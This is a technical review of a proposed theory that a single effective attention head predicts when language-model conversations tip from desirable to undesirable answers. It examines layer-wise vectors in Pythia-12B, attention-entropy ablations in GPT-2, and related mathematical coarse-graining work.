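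The experiment shows that the tip in this example still occurs with small disturbances and the usual parts of one block. It provides little evidence about trained weights, which are not small variations on the identity matrix. Training produces heads that attend to a preceding token, retrieve a phrase or suppress an answer, and feed-forward blocks that supply facts. Even fully random matrices, without the ten copies, wouldn't reproduce these specialized functions. Testing trained blocks would require inserting their actual weights and measuring how far the tipping point moves.

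### Evidence from chatbots

Johnson and Huo also look for signs of the mechanism in commercial chatbots, whose internal vectors they can't measure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o responses to high-risk prompts. Johnson and Huo point out that the rate varied by subject, from 44% for self-harm to 66% for eating disorders. This variation is consistent with their formula, but also with almost any other theory of harmful output.

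The group measured the gap in Pythia-12B for eight of its case studies, and the sign was right every time. They give the probability of this happening by chance as 0.0039, which again assumes a 50% chance of being right in each case. If the case studies were examples of harmful answers, always predicting D would also have scored eight out of eight. The vectors also came from a different model than the responses.

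A much larger dataset is a Stanford collection of conversations between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm. Johnson and Huo analyzed 207,443 chatbot messages to find what predicted an undesirable one. The odds ratio was 4.7 for the share of earlier messages that were undesirable, 2.7 for an undesirable user message just before, and 1.04, or almost no effect, for the length of the conversation. They say this pattern fits their theory, published 11 months before the data appeared, and rules out simpler explanations such as a conversation staying on one topic.

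The last conclusion is too strong. If each conversation had its own fixed rate of undesirable messages and nothing else mattered, the share of undesirable messages so far would be the best predictor of the next message, because it estimates that rate from many messages instead of one. Length would have no effect. Undesirable chatbot messages also came in clusters within conversations, which a fixed rate doesn't explain but a change of topic might. Johnson and Huo accept that this analysis tests the theory's predictions about behavior, not the vectors inside the model.

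### What a more demanding test would need

A better test would include many delayed cases, such as tips after two, five or twenty outputs. Researchers could then compare the predicted and observed counts instead of scoring each case only as "immediate" or "delayed". They would have to decide in advance how to scale the dot products and what counts as one output, because both choices change the predicted count.

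Tests should also compare the formula with a simple linear readout, such as a classifier trained on the same penultimate-layer vectors or the sign of the gap without the exponential factor. Suppose that on 100 independent questions the formula was right 89 times and the readout 80 times. If their predictions differed on 15 questions and the formula was right on 12 of those, a fair coin would get at least 12 of the 15 right less than 2% of the time. That would be evidence that the formula adds something to the vectors.

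Further tests should use new questions. The main score has relied on the same three since February, and Johnson and Huo's comparison of first-layer and penultimate-layer vectors used the same set of prompts. Adding Pythia-12B extended the test to a new model but kept the old questions. The replies should include negated sentences, and someone who hasn't seen the vectors or the predictions should label the replies by meaning.

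The one-head formula's most distinctive predictions are about changes to the prompt. Adding a second copy of A should double the unrounded tipping point, and adding a copy of B should lower it by exactly one. A linear readout of the current state doesn't make either prediction. Researchers could measure the vectors once, calculate the new tipping points before changing the prompts, and then count the outputs. If the predictions work only when researchers remeasure the vectors for each new prompt, the network is still calculating the effect of the change.

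## Two competing answers followed through Pythia-12B and GPT-2

The timing tests used vectors from a single layer, so they couldn't show where in a network the answers "Round" and "Flat" diverge. In May 2026, Johnson and Huo measured the vectors at every layer of Pythia-12B for the flat-Earth question. In July, Huo and Johnson measured how attention changes from layer to layer in GPT-2 small, then interfered with it one layer at a time. Both experiments are relevant to Johnson and Huo's February statement, which gave the final layers as an example of where most concept processing happens.

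### Sixty-five tokens in 36 layers

Johnson and Huo used 65 tokens: 5 from the question, 31 from phrases that express the desirable answer (B) and 29 from phrases that express the undesirable one (D). They recorded each token's vector, which has 5,120 numbers in this model, at the input and after each of the 36 layers. From these vectors they calculated the basin gap at every layer $L$:

$$x_L = C_L\cdot(D_L-B_L)$$

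Here $C_L$ is the average vector of the conversation so far at layer $L$, and $B_L$ and $D_L$ are the averages for the two sets of phrases at the same layer, with each phrase run through the model by itself. The axis from B to D therefore changes with depth. A large gap at layer 10 means that the conversation leans towards D in that layer's representation, but the direction of D there may differ from the one that matters at the end of the network.

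The two physicists also looked for clusters among the 65 tokens. They linked two tokens if the cosine similarity of their vectors was at least 0.90, and treated all tokens connected by a chain of links as one cluster. At each layer they recorded the share of tokens in the largest cluster and how much of each type it contained.

The gap was close to zero at the input, briefly favored the desirable answer, then shifted towards the undesirable one and grew by a factor of 405. From layer 17 to layer 28, the tokens formed a single connected cluster, while the separation between the B and D averages rose from 59% to 81% of its peak. The cluster split in the late layers. Johnson and Huo compare this merging and splitting to the behavior of animal groups.

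It may seem odd that two kinds of content can move apart inside one cluster. But token vectors often have a large part in common. Ethayarajh's comparison of GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, for instance, found that a model's vectors tend to point within a narrow cone. Imagine that every token's vector is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. The cosine between any two tokens is then

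$$\frac{3^2}{3^2+1^2}=0.90$$

so every token is linked to every other, although their individual parts have nothing in common. Subtracting B from D removes the shared part, which is why the separation can grow while the cosines stay high.

The same example suggests caution about the late split. If the shared part shrank from 3 to 2.9, every cosine would fall to 0.89 and the cluster would break up, even though the difference between B and D had not changed. Chains of links are also a problem, because a cosine of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so two links can join tokens that are 52 degrees apart. Johnson and Huo repeated the calculation with other thresholds and prompts, which makes it less likely that the result depends on the 0.90 cut-off. The clusters are still a less direct measure of the two answers than the separation between their averages.

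That separation had reached 59% of its peak by layer 17, which is 47% of the way through the network, and 81% by layer 28, which is 78% of the way. So the last eight layers could add only about a fifth of the peak value. Layers 17 to 28 also lie within the range where Gurnee and colleagues found abstract content in Claude, from 38% to 92% of the depth. Huo and Johnson conclude that the network builds the arrangement of B and D through its depth, and that the input vectors do not supply it ready for use. If building the distinction between two answers counts as processing a concept, this is fairly clear evidence that most of that processing does not happen in the final layers.

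In their PNAS Nexus paper, Johnson and Huo say that the layers fuse the competing basins into a shared subspace, and that the one-head formula assumes this arrangement. A delayed tip requires $B\cdot D$ to be larger than $B\cdot B$, so D must be more than 1/cosine times as long as B, where the cosine is that of the angle between them. D would have to be more than twice as long at a cosine of 0.5, but only about 11% longer at 0.9. Fusion therefore makes a delayed tip easier. However, the single cluster in Pythia-12B ended at layer 28, and the formula uses vectors from layer 35. The B and D averages may still point in similar directions there, but the cluster at layers 17 to 28 doesn't show that they do.

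### What a 405-fold increase means

Steady growth could explain why the size of the gap makes the decision look late, even if no layer did more than another. A gap growing at a constant rate would need to grow about 19% per layer to increase 405-fold between the first layer and the penultimate one. The last four of those layers would then supply half of the final gap. The real growth was less regular, since the gap changed sign near the start, but any quantity that compounds gains more in later layers.

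Longer vectors may also account for part of the growth, since the gap is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$x_L=\|C_L\|\;\|D_L-B_L\|\;\cos\theta_L$$

where $\theta_L$ is the angle between the conversation's vector and the axis from B to D. If both lengths grew tenfold, they would account for a factor of 100, and the cosine would only have to rise from 0.05 to 0.20 to supply the rest. The supplement to the July paper separates the distance between the averages, the alignment and the growth in length, though Huo and Johnson give no figures for these parts in the article itself.

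Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, positive or negative. From that starting point, perfect alignment alone would increase the gap only 72-fold. A 405-fold increase therefore requires longer vectors, a larger separation between B and D, or a starting value unusually close to zero. The last is possible because the gap started near zero and crossed it. A gap that ends at 40.5 has grown 405-fold if it began at 0.1 but only 135-fold if it began at 0.3, and the difference between those starting values may not be meaningful. The same caution applies to the 617-fold growth that Johnson and Huo report in PNAS Nexus.

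For the control question about the capital of France, the gap grew only 25-fold. This comparison is the best argument that longer vectors don't explain all of the growth for the flat-Earth question, because vectors should lengthen for any question. If the control's growth came entirely from longer vectors, and the flat-Earth vectors lengthened equally, better alignment and greater separation would account for the remaining factor of about 16, which is still large. But this estimate rests on one question of each kind, and both ratios start from small and therefore unreliable numbers. In the six smaller models, the control's gap didn't have a consistent sign.

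A transformer removes most of the effect of vector length before it makes its prediction, so it matters how much of the gap's growth comes from length. After the last layer, normalization rescales the vector, so a vector ten times as long gives essentially the same logits. A gap that grew only because the vectors became longer would not make the model prefer "Flat" any more strongly. Length does make a preference harder to reverse, because when a later layer adds a vector of a given size, the direction of a longer vector changes less. In the one-head formula, by contrast, raw length directly affects both the exponential factor and the condition for a delayed tip. The 405-fold figure therefore doesn't measure how much stronger the network's preference becomes.

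It is also somewhat unclear what the axis represents. Johnson and Huo compared D minus B in the penultimate layer of Pythia-12B with a "refusal direction", the kind of vector other researchers have used to control whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. The cosine was 0.04 for the capital of France, but between 0.38 and 0.65 for the three loaded questions. They conclude that they have not simply rediscovered the refusal direction. The figures support this, because even a cosine of 0.65 accounts for only 42% of a vector's squared length.

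The overlap is nevertheless far above the 0.014 expected by chance. Pythia-12B was trained only to predict text, not to refuse requests, so the shared part may represent dubious or dangerous subject matter in general. The control's axis has almost none of this shared part. Some of the difference between 405-fold and 25-fold growth could therefore come from this general component rather than from the choice between a round and a flat Earth.

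All these measurements read vectors without changing them. To find out when the answer is settled, researchers could copy only the vector's component along the B–D axis from one run into another, first at layer 10, then at layer 20, and so on. If a copy at layer 20 changed the answer but later layers corrected a copy at layer 10, the choice would depend on something between those layers. Researchers could also keep the penultimate layer's axis fixed and add up what each attention layer and feed-forward block contributes along it. This form of direct attribution would show whether attention supplies any of the growth. The total gap doesn't separate attention's contribution from that of the feed-forward blocks, which an effective head lacks.

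### How widely GPT-2 spreads its attention

The July experiment looks at attention itself. Huo and Johnson use the word "disorder" for how widely a token spreads its attention, and measure it by entropy. If the token at position $q$ gives the weight $H_{kq}$ to the token at position $k$, its disorder is

$$S(q)=-\frac{1}{\log q}\sum_{k\le q}H_{kq}\log H_{kq}$$

The disorder is 0 if all the weight goes to one token and 1 if every token gets the same weight. The softmax weights for scores of 2, 1 and 0 have a disorder of 0.76. Multiplying the scores by four gives the first token 98% of the weight and lowers the disorder to 0.08.

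Huo and Johnson used 360 prompts, 60 for each of six sentence structures. For every layer, they averaged the attention patterns of the 12 heads, giving more weight to heads whose combined value and output matrices have larger entries. They then calculated the disorder of that average at the prompt's last token. They did this for the full network and two reduced versions.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Feed-forward blocks | Normalization | Attention in the deeper layers |
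|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes | Concentrated, except in layer 12 |
| Without feed-forward blocks | No | Yes | Spread widely |
| Attention only | No | No | Concentrated, except in layer 12 |

The heads are averaged before disorder is measured, so a high value is ambiguous. If 12 heads each put all their weight on a different one of 12 tokens, every head has a disorder of 0 but their average has a disorder of 1. A low value is easier to interpret, since it requires most of the heads with large matrices to concentrate on the same few tokens. This overlap makes it easier to combine the heads within a layer, because heads with the same attention pattern differ only in what they copy.

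Low disorder in those layers doesn't mean that they process concepts, though. Elhage and colleagues found that an induction head with nothing to copy attends to a marker at the start of the text and has almost no effect. A layer would have low disorder if it were full of such heads, or if its heads all attended to the one word that decides the answer.

The reduced versions show that feed-forward blocks help determine where the heads attend. In the attention-only version, nothing keeps the vectors at a constant length, so they grow from layer to layer. The dot products grow with them, and the softmax concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. The full network normalizes the input to each block, which prevents vector growth from increasing the dot products. Huo and Johnson attribute its concentrated attention to the learned query and key matrices and the feed-forward blocks. When they removed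 the feed-forward blocks but kept the normalization, attention stayed spread out.

They emphasize that two very different designs reach the same low-disorder limit. But if the designs reach it for different reasons, the attention-only version does not simplify how the full one works. The middle-row version, which has GPT-2's own attention and normalization, lacks the pattern. All three versions also use weights trained in the full GPT-2, so a network trained without feed-forward blocks might behave differently.

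Layer 12, which the one-head formula replaces, is the exception in the full network because its attention is broad again. If each head spreads its attention over much of the prompt, one broad pattern might represent them reasonably well. But if the heads attend to different tokens and copy different things from them, one pattern could match their average and still lose the connection between each token and what each head copies from it. The disorder of the averaged pattern doesn't distinguish these cases, but reporting each head's own disorder alongside it would.

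Attention also became concentrated with depth in three larger versions of GPT-2, with 24, 36 and 48 layers, and in Pythia-160M. Removing only the feed-forward blocks from Pythia-160M left its attention spread out, as it did in GPT-2. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one small network.

### When tokens attend only to themselves

To test whether a layer's attention is needed, Huo and Johnson forced every token in that layer to attend only to itself. Each head still applies its value and output matrices, but only to the token's own vector, so the layer can process each token but can't move information between tokens. Switching off the heads would remove their processing as well. They left the feed-forward block and all other layers unchanged.

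The researchers let the changed network generate 60 tokens for each prompt, always choosing the most likely one. Under these conditions GPT-2 tends to get stuck in a loop. The period of the loop is the number of tokens in the repeated passage, so "the the the" has a period of 1 and a repeated five-token sentence has a period of 5. For each layer, they compared the distribution of periods across all prompts, $Q$, with the distribution $P$ from the unchanged network. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

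$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if they don't overlap. For example, if the share of prompts with a period of 1 rose from 20% to 90%, and the rest had a period of 5 both times, the divergence would be about 0.40.

The distribution changed least when Huo and Johnson made the replacement in a layer with concentrated attention (low disorder). In layers with widely spread attention (high disorder), the change was often drastic, and the network repeated a single token. Tests on the other models showed the same general association. Replacing a high-disorder layer also tended to trap the output in a loop immediately, while replacing a low-disorder layer had a weaker effect and the loop started later.

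This is useful evidence for the claim about few layers, since it suggests that the network can do without moving information in some layers, at least by this measure. Those layers are the deeper ones, except layer 12. The network depends most on the layers where attention still mixes information from many tokens, which in the full GPT-2 come mostly before attention becomes concentrated. This agrees with Csordás and colleagues, who found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little influence on later tokens. If one had to pick a few layers to represent how a conversation affects the next word, these experiments would favor early ones, plus perhaps the last.

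The difference may come from depth rather than disorder. A change in an early layer has more chances to spread because more layers follow it, and Kim and colleagues found that removing attention from the first layer did by far the most damage in GPT-2. The two effects are hard to separate because the model has only 12 layers, and Huo and Johnson mark layers 1 and 12 as special cases, which leaves ten.

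A small effect is also easier to explain for some layers than for others. Attention has low disorder both when a layer's heads attend mostly to the current token and when they attend mostly to the first token of the text. In the first case, forcing the heads to attend to the current token changes almost nothing, so the attention measurements already explain a small effect. In the second case, the replacement makes the heads copy something they normally don't, so a small effect would be more informative.

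The outcome measure is also rather insensitive to meaning. A reply that repeats "The Earth is flat" can have the same period as one that repeats "The Earth is round". The distributions could even match exactly if two prompts swapped periods, one going from 3 to 7 and the other from 7 to 3. An intervention could therefore change many answers and still have a divergence near zero. Counting how often the replacement changes a B reply into a D reply would be a more relevant test for a theory about good and bad output.

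### One layer at a time or all together

Even a perfect score on these single replacements wouldn't show that the network could lose all those layers together. The simplified network in the July paper, which has neither feed-forward blocks nor normalization, makes this easy to calculate. Take a prompt A followed by one B, and let the B position give A a weight of 0.3 in every layer, with the other 0.7 going to itself. The residual connection keeps a full copy of the old vector each time. After $\ell$ layers, the share of the vector at B that comes from A is

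$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{0.3}{2}\right)^{\ell}=1-0.85^{\,\ell}$$

With 12 layers, the share is 86%. It falls to 83% if the B position attends only to itself in any single layer, to 62% if it does so in six layers, and to zero if it does so in all 12. An experimenter who tested the layers only one at a time would see just the first drop and conclude that none of them matters much.

In the real GPT-2, the last step needs no calculation. If the tokens in every layer attended only to themselves, the next word would depend only on the last token and its position, so the model would give the same reply to "Is the Earth flat?" and "Is the tire flat?" whenever the question mark was in the same position in both.

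Redundancy can hide the importance of layers, just as the backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit hid the importance of the name movers. Single-layer tests leave all such backups in place. Replacing several layers at once may also give the remaining layers inputs unlike any in training, so the combined damage could be larger than the sum of the separate effects.

Huo and Johnson therefore claim only that changing low-disorder layers one at a time is less disruptive. Their simplified theory predicts that a few early layers can set the tipping point, but the interventions on GPT-2 don't test that prediction.

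A direct test would replace attention with self-only attention in layer 11, then in layers 10 and 11, then in layers 9 to 11, and so on downwards, leaving layer 12 unchanged. The point at which GPT-2's answers begin to change would indicate how many layers of communication the network needs. If the answers stayed the same with self-only attention in, say, layers 6 to 11, the case for merging those layers would be much stronger than it is now. Layers 1 to 5 and all the feed-forward blocks would still have to stay.

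## The mathematics of collapsing many heads and layers into one

Replacing one layer's attention can show that GPT-2 tolerates the change, but it doesn't give a formula for a single head that could replace several layers. To find one, Huo and Johnson simplify the transformer by removing the feed-forward blocks and the normalization. They then run the network on one text and record every attention pattern. If these patterns stay fixed, the output depends linearly on the starting vectors, and the whole stack becomes a product of matrices.

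### Every route through the stack

Let the matrix $R$ have one column for each token's vector. The attention pattern $H^{(t)}$ of layer $t$ also has one column per token, which lists the weights that token gives to itself and to earlier tokens. Each column adds up to one. If the layer has one head, and $W^{(t)}$ is the product of its output and value matrices, the layer computes

$$R^{(t)} = R^{(t-1)} + W^{(t)}R^{(t-1)}H^{(t)}$$

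Multiplying by $H$ from the right mixes the tokens, and multiplying by $W$ from the left transforms each vector. For two layers, this expands to

$$R^{(2)} = R^{(0)} + W^{(1)}R^{(0)}H^{(1)} + W^{(2)}R^{(0)}H^{(2)} + W^{(2)}W^{(1)}R^{(0)}H^{(1)}H^{(2)}$$

Each term is a route that information can take.

| Route | What mixes the tokens | What transforms the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Past both heads | Nothing | Nothing |
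| Through layer 1 only | $H^{(1)}$ | $W^{(1)}$ |
| Through layer 2 only | $H^{(2)}$ | $W^{(2)}$ |
| Through both | $H^{(1)}H^{(2)}$ | $W^{(2)}W^{(1)}$ |

The last route is a virtual head of the kind that Elhage and colleagues obtained from a similar expansion. For $\ell$ layers, Huo and Johnson write the stack as an ordered product, which they call the propagator:

$$\mathcal U(\ell) = \big[I + (H^{(\ell)})^{\top}\otimes W^{(\ell)}\big]\cdots\big[I + (H^{(1)})^{\top}\otimes W^{(1)}\big]$$

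The symbol $\otimes$ joins a matrix that acts on token positions to one that acts on the entries of each vector. Multiplying out the brackets gives $2^{\ell}$ routes for $\ell$ layers with one head each, or 4,096 for 12 layers. In GPT-2 small, every bracket would have 13 terms, one for each head and one for the residual connection, giving $13^{12}$ routes, or about 23 trillion.

The propagator is exact for the recorded run, but it doesn't predict the attention patterns. A new token adds a column to every pattern, and a different prompt can change all of them, so the network has to run before anyone can write down the product. The missing normalization is a smaller problem. Elhage and colleagues point out that neighboring weights can absorb all of it except a variable scaling, which a researcher could record along with the attention patterns. Omitting the feed-forward blocks is more serious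 because their nonlinear step is a large part of what they contribute.

### When the collapse is exact

If every $W$ is the identity matrix, the layers do nothing but average, and the product contains only attention patterns:

$$R^{(t)} = R^{(0)}L^{(t)}, \qquad L^{(t)} = \big(I+H^{(1)}\big)\cdots\big(I+H^{(t)}\big)$$

Each factor doubles the column sums, so each column of $L^{(t)}$ sums to $2^t$. Dividing by $2^t$ gives nonnegative weights that sum to one in each column, like an attention pattern.

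Take two tokens. The first can attend only to itself, and the second splits its attention evenly in every layer. The tables for one and two layers are

$$\tfrac12(I+H) = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.25\\ 0 & 0.75\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Big[\tfrac12(I+H)\Big]^2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.4375\\ 0 & 0.5625\end{pmatrix}$$

The first token's share of the second token's vector is 0.25 after one layer and 0.4375 after two. For this text, the two layers collapse exactly into a single head with weights of 0.4375 and 0.5625 and no residual connection, except that the head's output vector is a quarter as long.

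A real head, however, has to calculate its weights from the token vectors. For a single text, scores equal to the logarithms of the desired weights give exactly those weights. Matching the desired weights across several texts is harder, because in a softmax the ratio between two weights depends only on the query and the two keys. Adding a third token therefore lowers both weights in the same proportion, whereas in a stack of layers it can also change their ratio.

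Suppose a text contains "money", "bank" and "it". In layer 1, "bank" attends to "money", and in layer 2, "it" attends to "bank". Otherwise, each token attends to itself. After two layers, the vector at "it" is half "it", a quarter "bank" and a quarter "money". If "river" is added at the start and "bank" attends to "river" instead, the share of "money" falls to zero, while "bank" keeps its quarter. One head that reads the starting vectors without position encoding can't reproduce this change, because giving "money" and "bank" equal weights in the first text would also make their weights equal in the second. A head that reads vectors from a higher layer would avoid the problem, since the vector at "bank" would already contain "river".

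### Why trained matrices prevent an exact collapse

Trained value and output matrices differ from head to head and are not identity matrices. Elhage and colleagues describe a head as a pair of matrices, one that mixes tokens and one that transforms vectors. A stack is a sum of many such pairs, which reduces to a single pair only in special cases.

If all the routes transform vectors in the same way, we can add up their mixing matrices, as we did with the identity matrices above. If all the routes mix tokens in the same way, we can add up the matrices that transform the vectors. We can merge heads in the same layer this way if they have identical attention patterns, although in GPT-2 small the merged head could need value vectors of 768 numbers instead of 64.

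Two simple heads can violate both conditions. Suppose every vector has two entries. One head attends to the first token and copies only the first entry, and the other attends to the second token and copies only the second entry. If the tokens are (5, 1) and (2, 7), the combined output is (5, 7). A single head averages the tokens before transforming them, so no fixed weights and matrices can take one entry from each token for every input.

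The best one-pair approximation provides a measure of the error. For each route $i$, write the mixing matrix as a long vector $a_i$ and the transforming matrix as a long vector $b_i$. The whole stack then becomes the table $\sum_i a_i b_i^{\top}$. A single pair corresponds to a table of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one another. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a table into such pieces, finds the closest one. If $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value, the share of the table's squared size that the best single pair misses is

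$$1-\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

In the two-head example, both singular values are equal and the error is 50%. The best single head does no better than keeping only one of the original two.

Even one head with a residual connection is not equivalent to a head without one. If the second of two tokens splits its attention evenly and the head rotates two-entry vectors by 90 degrees, the best single pair misses about 13% of the calculation at that token. These percentages are minimum errors because the best pair may include negative attention weights, which a softmax can't produce.

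A model that has to predict only which of two answers wins can be simpler. With fixed attention patterns, the gap between the undesirable answer (D) and the desirable one (B) is a sum over the starting vectors $r_j$ of the tokens,

$$x = \sum_j g_j\cdot r_j$$

where the vector $g_j$ combines all the routes from token $j$ to the output. A single head requires every $g_j$ to point in the same direction, so that the tokens differ only in weight. Huo and Johnson have already run a version of GPT-2 with only attention, and researchers could calculate the $g_j$ for that version and apply the same error formula to them. A small error on many prompts would support one effective head for this choice, even if the head reproduced nothing else in the network.

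### The tipping point with many layers

To extend their tipping formula to any number of layers, Huo and Johnson return to identity matrices. The prompt is a single vector A, and the model has produced $n$ copies of B. After $t$ layers, the vector at the last position is

$$2^t\big[pA+(1-p)B\big], \qquad p = \frac{L^{(t)}_{1,\,n+1}}{2^t}$$

where $p$ is the prompt's share. B and D are tied when the dot product of this vector with $D-B$ is zero, which happens at the share

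$$p^* = \frac{B\cdot(D-B)}{(A-B)\cdot(B-D)}$$

For a delayed tip, the output changes to D when $p$ falls below $p^*$. The number of layers doesn't appear on the right side, so depth affects the timing only by changing how much of the prompt reaches the last position.

$p^*$ is about 0.209 for the vectors in the earlier worked example. With one head in a single layer and no residual connection, $p$ is the softmax weight on A, which was 0.259 after two copies of B and 0.189 after three. The weight first falls below $p^*$ after the third copy, so the one-head prediction is three B outputs.

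Restoring the residual connection halves the prompt's share, to 0.206 after one B, which is why that version of the example tipped after a single B. Adding a second layer raises the share at that position to 0.317, and B again scores highest. Extra layers also delay the tip in Huo and Johnson's simulations, but each one adds less delay than the last.

They explain the delay by proving that every layer adds some of A to every position. But that isn't quite enough, because the threshold depends on the prompt's share, and the total also doubles with each layer. The share at position $n$ changes according to

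$$p_n^{(t)} = \tfrac12\Big(p_n^{(t-1)}+\sum_{j\le n}H^{(t)}_{jn}\,p_j^{(t-1)}\Big)$$

A token's share of the prompt, A, rises only if the positions it attends to contain, on average, more of A than the token does. This is true whenever earlier positions contain more of A than later ones, as they do in the minimal model after its first layer. With learned attention, the share could fall, because a token that copied much of A in layer 1 could attend mostly to copies of B in layer 2.

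### An effective depth of about five layers

The delay levels off because attention in the minimal model soon stops mixing tokens. As in the attention-only GPT-2, the vectors grow from layer to layer, here roughly doubling each time, until each token attends almost only to itself. Once $H$ is close to the identity, $I+H$ is close to $2I$, and the layer only makes the vectors longer. Huo and Johnson write this as

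$$L^{(\ell)} \approx 2^{\,\ell-\ell_{\text{eff}}}\big(I+H^{(1)}\big)\cdots\big(I+H^{(\ell_{\text{eff}})}\big)$$

and find that an effective depth $\ell_{\text{eff}}$ of about five is enough for stacks of up to 20 layers.

This reduces depth, but it doesn't support Johnson and Huo's statement about the final layers. In the minimal model, the first five layers set the tipping point and the later ones are redundant. This doesn't strictly contradict their statement, because a model that only averages its starting vectors can't build a concept at any depth. Still, the theory gives no reason to focus on the final layers. The remaining five layers also don't amount to one head, since their product contains 32 routes. Those routes merge into one averaging table only because the value matrices are identities.

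The number five does not carry over to other designs either. Halving the vectors after each layer keeps their lengths similar, and attention tends towards equal weights. The prompt's share then keeps rising, and Huo and Johnson report that adding layers delays the tip without limit. In the two-token example, the first token's share after $t$ layers is $1-0.75^t$, or 97% after 12.

The full GPT-2's attention also becomes concentrated in most of the deeper layers, but for other reasons. The number of GPT-2 layers that still mix tokens therefore has to be measured and cannot be derived from the minimal model.

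### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) had already used the averaging table as a diagnostic tool in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, to find which input tokens contribute to a vector high in the network. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer, averages the result with the identity matrix, and multiplies the resulting tables through the layers. With one head per layer, this product equals Huo and Johnson's $L^{(t)}/2^t$. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes an entry of a two-layer table as a sum over paths, which are the propagator's routes without their vector transformations.

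Abnar and Zuidema tested how well rollout collapses a network by comparing its results with measurements of each token's importance. They trained a six-layer network with eight heads per layer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Then they replaced each input token with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. They also calculated gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token, and did the same for a ready-made six-layer model that classifies sentiment. The table gives rank correlations between attention and importance, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

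| Attention measure | Verb task, placeholder | Verb task, gradients | Sentiment, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 alone | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Layer 6 alone | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout through all six | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |

For the verb task, rollout was much better than last-layer attention but hardly better than first-layer attention. For sentiment, none of the three was closely related to importance. A table that ignores the value matrices can therefore rank tokens fairly well in a small network trained for one task and still fail in a model with broader training. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds that Abnar and Zuidema didn't use benchmarks that determine importance independently of the network.

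Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, a variant that treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the largest possible flow from each input token. It matched the gradients somewhat better on the verb task, with a correlation of 0.61. The same attention patterns can therefore give different summary tables, depending on whether a weight is treated as a proportion or a capacity.

Their warning about decoders, the type of transformer used in ChatGPT, is directly relevant to the tipping theory. In a decoder, tokens can't attend to later ones, so rollout favors the start of the text. In the two-token example, the first token ends up with 97% of the weight after 12 layers, regardless of its meaning. Huo and Johnson put the prompt A in first position, so some of the "prompt memory" that delays their tip comes from its position, and a "Hello" at the start of the conversation would get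 the same advantage.

### Limits with very many layers

A different way to simplify the stack is to let the number of layers grow until depth behaves like continuous time. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, treats each token as a point $x_i$ on a sphere that moves towards a weighted average of all the points:

$$\dot x_i = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_k}}$$

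The projection $P_{x_i}$ replaces normalization by keeping the point on the sphere, and $\beta$ controls how strongly attention favors similar tokens. The model has one head with identity matrices and no feed-forward blocks, and every token can attend to every other. A further "mean-field" step replaces the individual tokens with a smooth density when there are very many of them.

Here a single attention rule does represent the whole stack, but it acts at every depth, and applying it only once can give a very different result. In three or more dimensions, all the tokens eventually reach the same point from almost any starting arrangement. They can first spend a long time in several separate clusters, which Rigollet considers the useful regime. Once all the tokens have merged, "round" and "flat" have identical vectors, so the model can no longer separate the two answers.

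Rigollet's example of a trained network is ALBERT, whose token vectors become steadily more alike through the layers. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it is much closer to this theory than GPT-2 is.

Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, allow every head and layer to have different weights, which they draw at random and independently. Each of the $L$ layers takes a step of size $\eta$, averaged over $H$ heads. As the steps shrink and the layers multiply, with $T=\eta L$ fixed, the network approaches a continuous process made up of the average effect of a head plus random fluctuations. For any sufficiently smooth measurement of the tokens, the expected values for the network and for its limit differ by at most

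$$C e^{CT}\,\eta\,(T+1)\,\max(1,\alpha), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{H}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on how much the heads vary, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $\eta$, $\alpha$ or $L$. If $T$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is below 1, doubling the number of layers and halving the step halves the bound. When $T\alpha$ is close to zero, for instance because there are very many heads, the fluctuations vanish and the average head is enough. This coarse-graining has a condition and an error bound, neither of which Johnson and Huo's effective head has.

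The same theory also shows how badly averaging can fail. If the value matrices are random with a mean of zero, an effective head made by averaging would not move the tokens at all. With the actual heads, the tokens do move, and in some of the cases that Koubbi and colleagues analyze they still cluster, entirely because of the differences between heads.

The theorem applies only to a network before training, because training makes the weights of different layers depend on one another. Koubbi and colleagues still take it as support for approximating trained deep transformers by models that use the same weights in every layer, which goes further than the theorem does. Such a model would still run its block many times. They expect feed-forward blocks to fit into the theory as additional terms but don't prove it.

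### What remains after repeated coarse-graining

Physicists use renormalization to find which details of a system still matter after repeated coarse-graining. A "relevant" detail grows in importance at each step, and an "irrelevant" one fades. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, treat each layer as one coarse-graining step and ask whether attention is relevant in this sense.

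They trained six-layer networks, with one head per layer, to fill in missing symbols in artificial sequences, and compared them with networks that had only feed-forward blocks. In some sequences, the influence of a symbol faded after about one step, and attention did not usefully improve performance. In others, it lasted for about seven steps, and attention lowered the loss by 0.21 nats. Whether a network can do without attention therefore depends on its data as well as its design.

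For the longer-range sequences, Haggi-Mani and Rish switched off one head at a time and measured how much closer the network's internal vectors came to those of the network without attention. Switching off the first layer's head raised the similarity score by 0.119, and switching off any other head raised it by 0.008 to 0.027.

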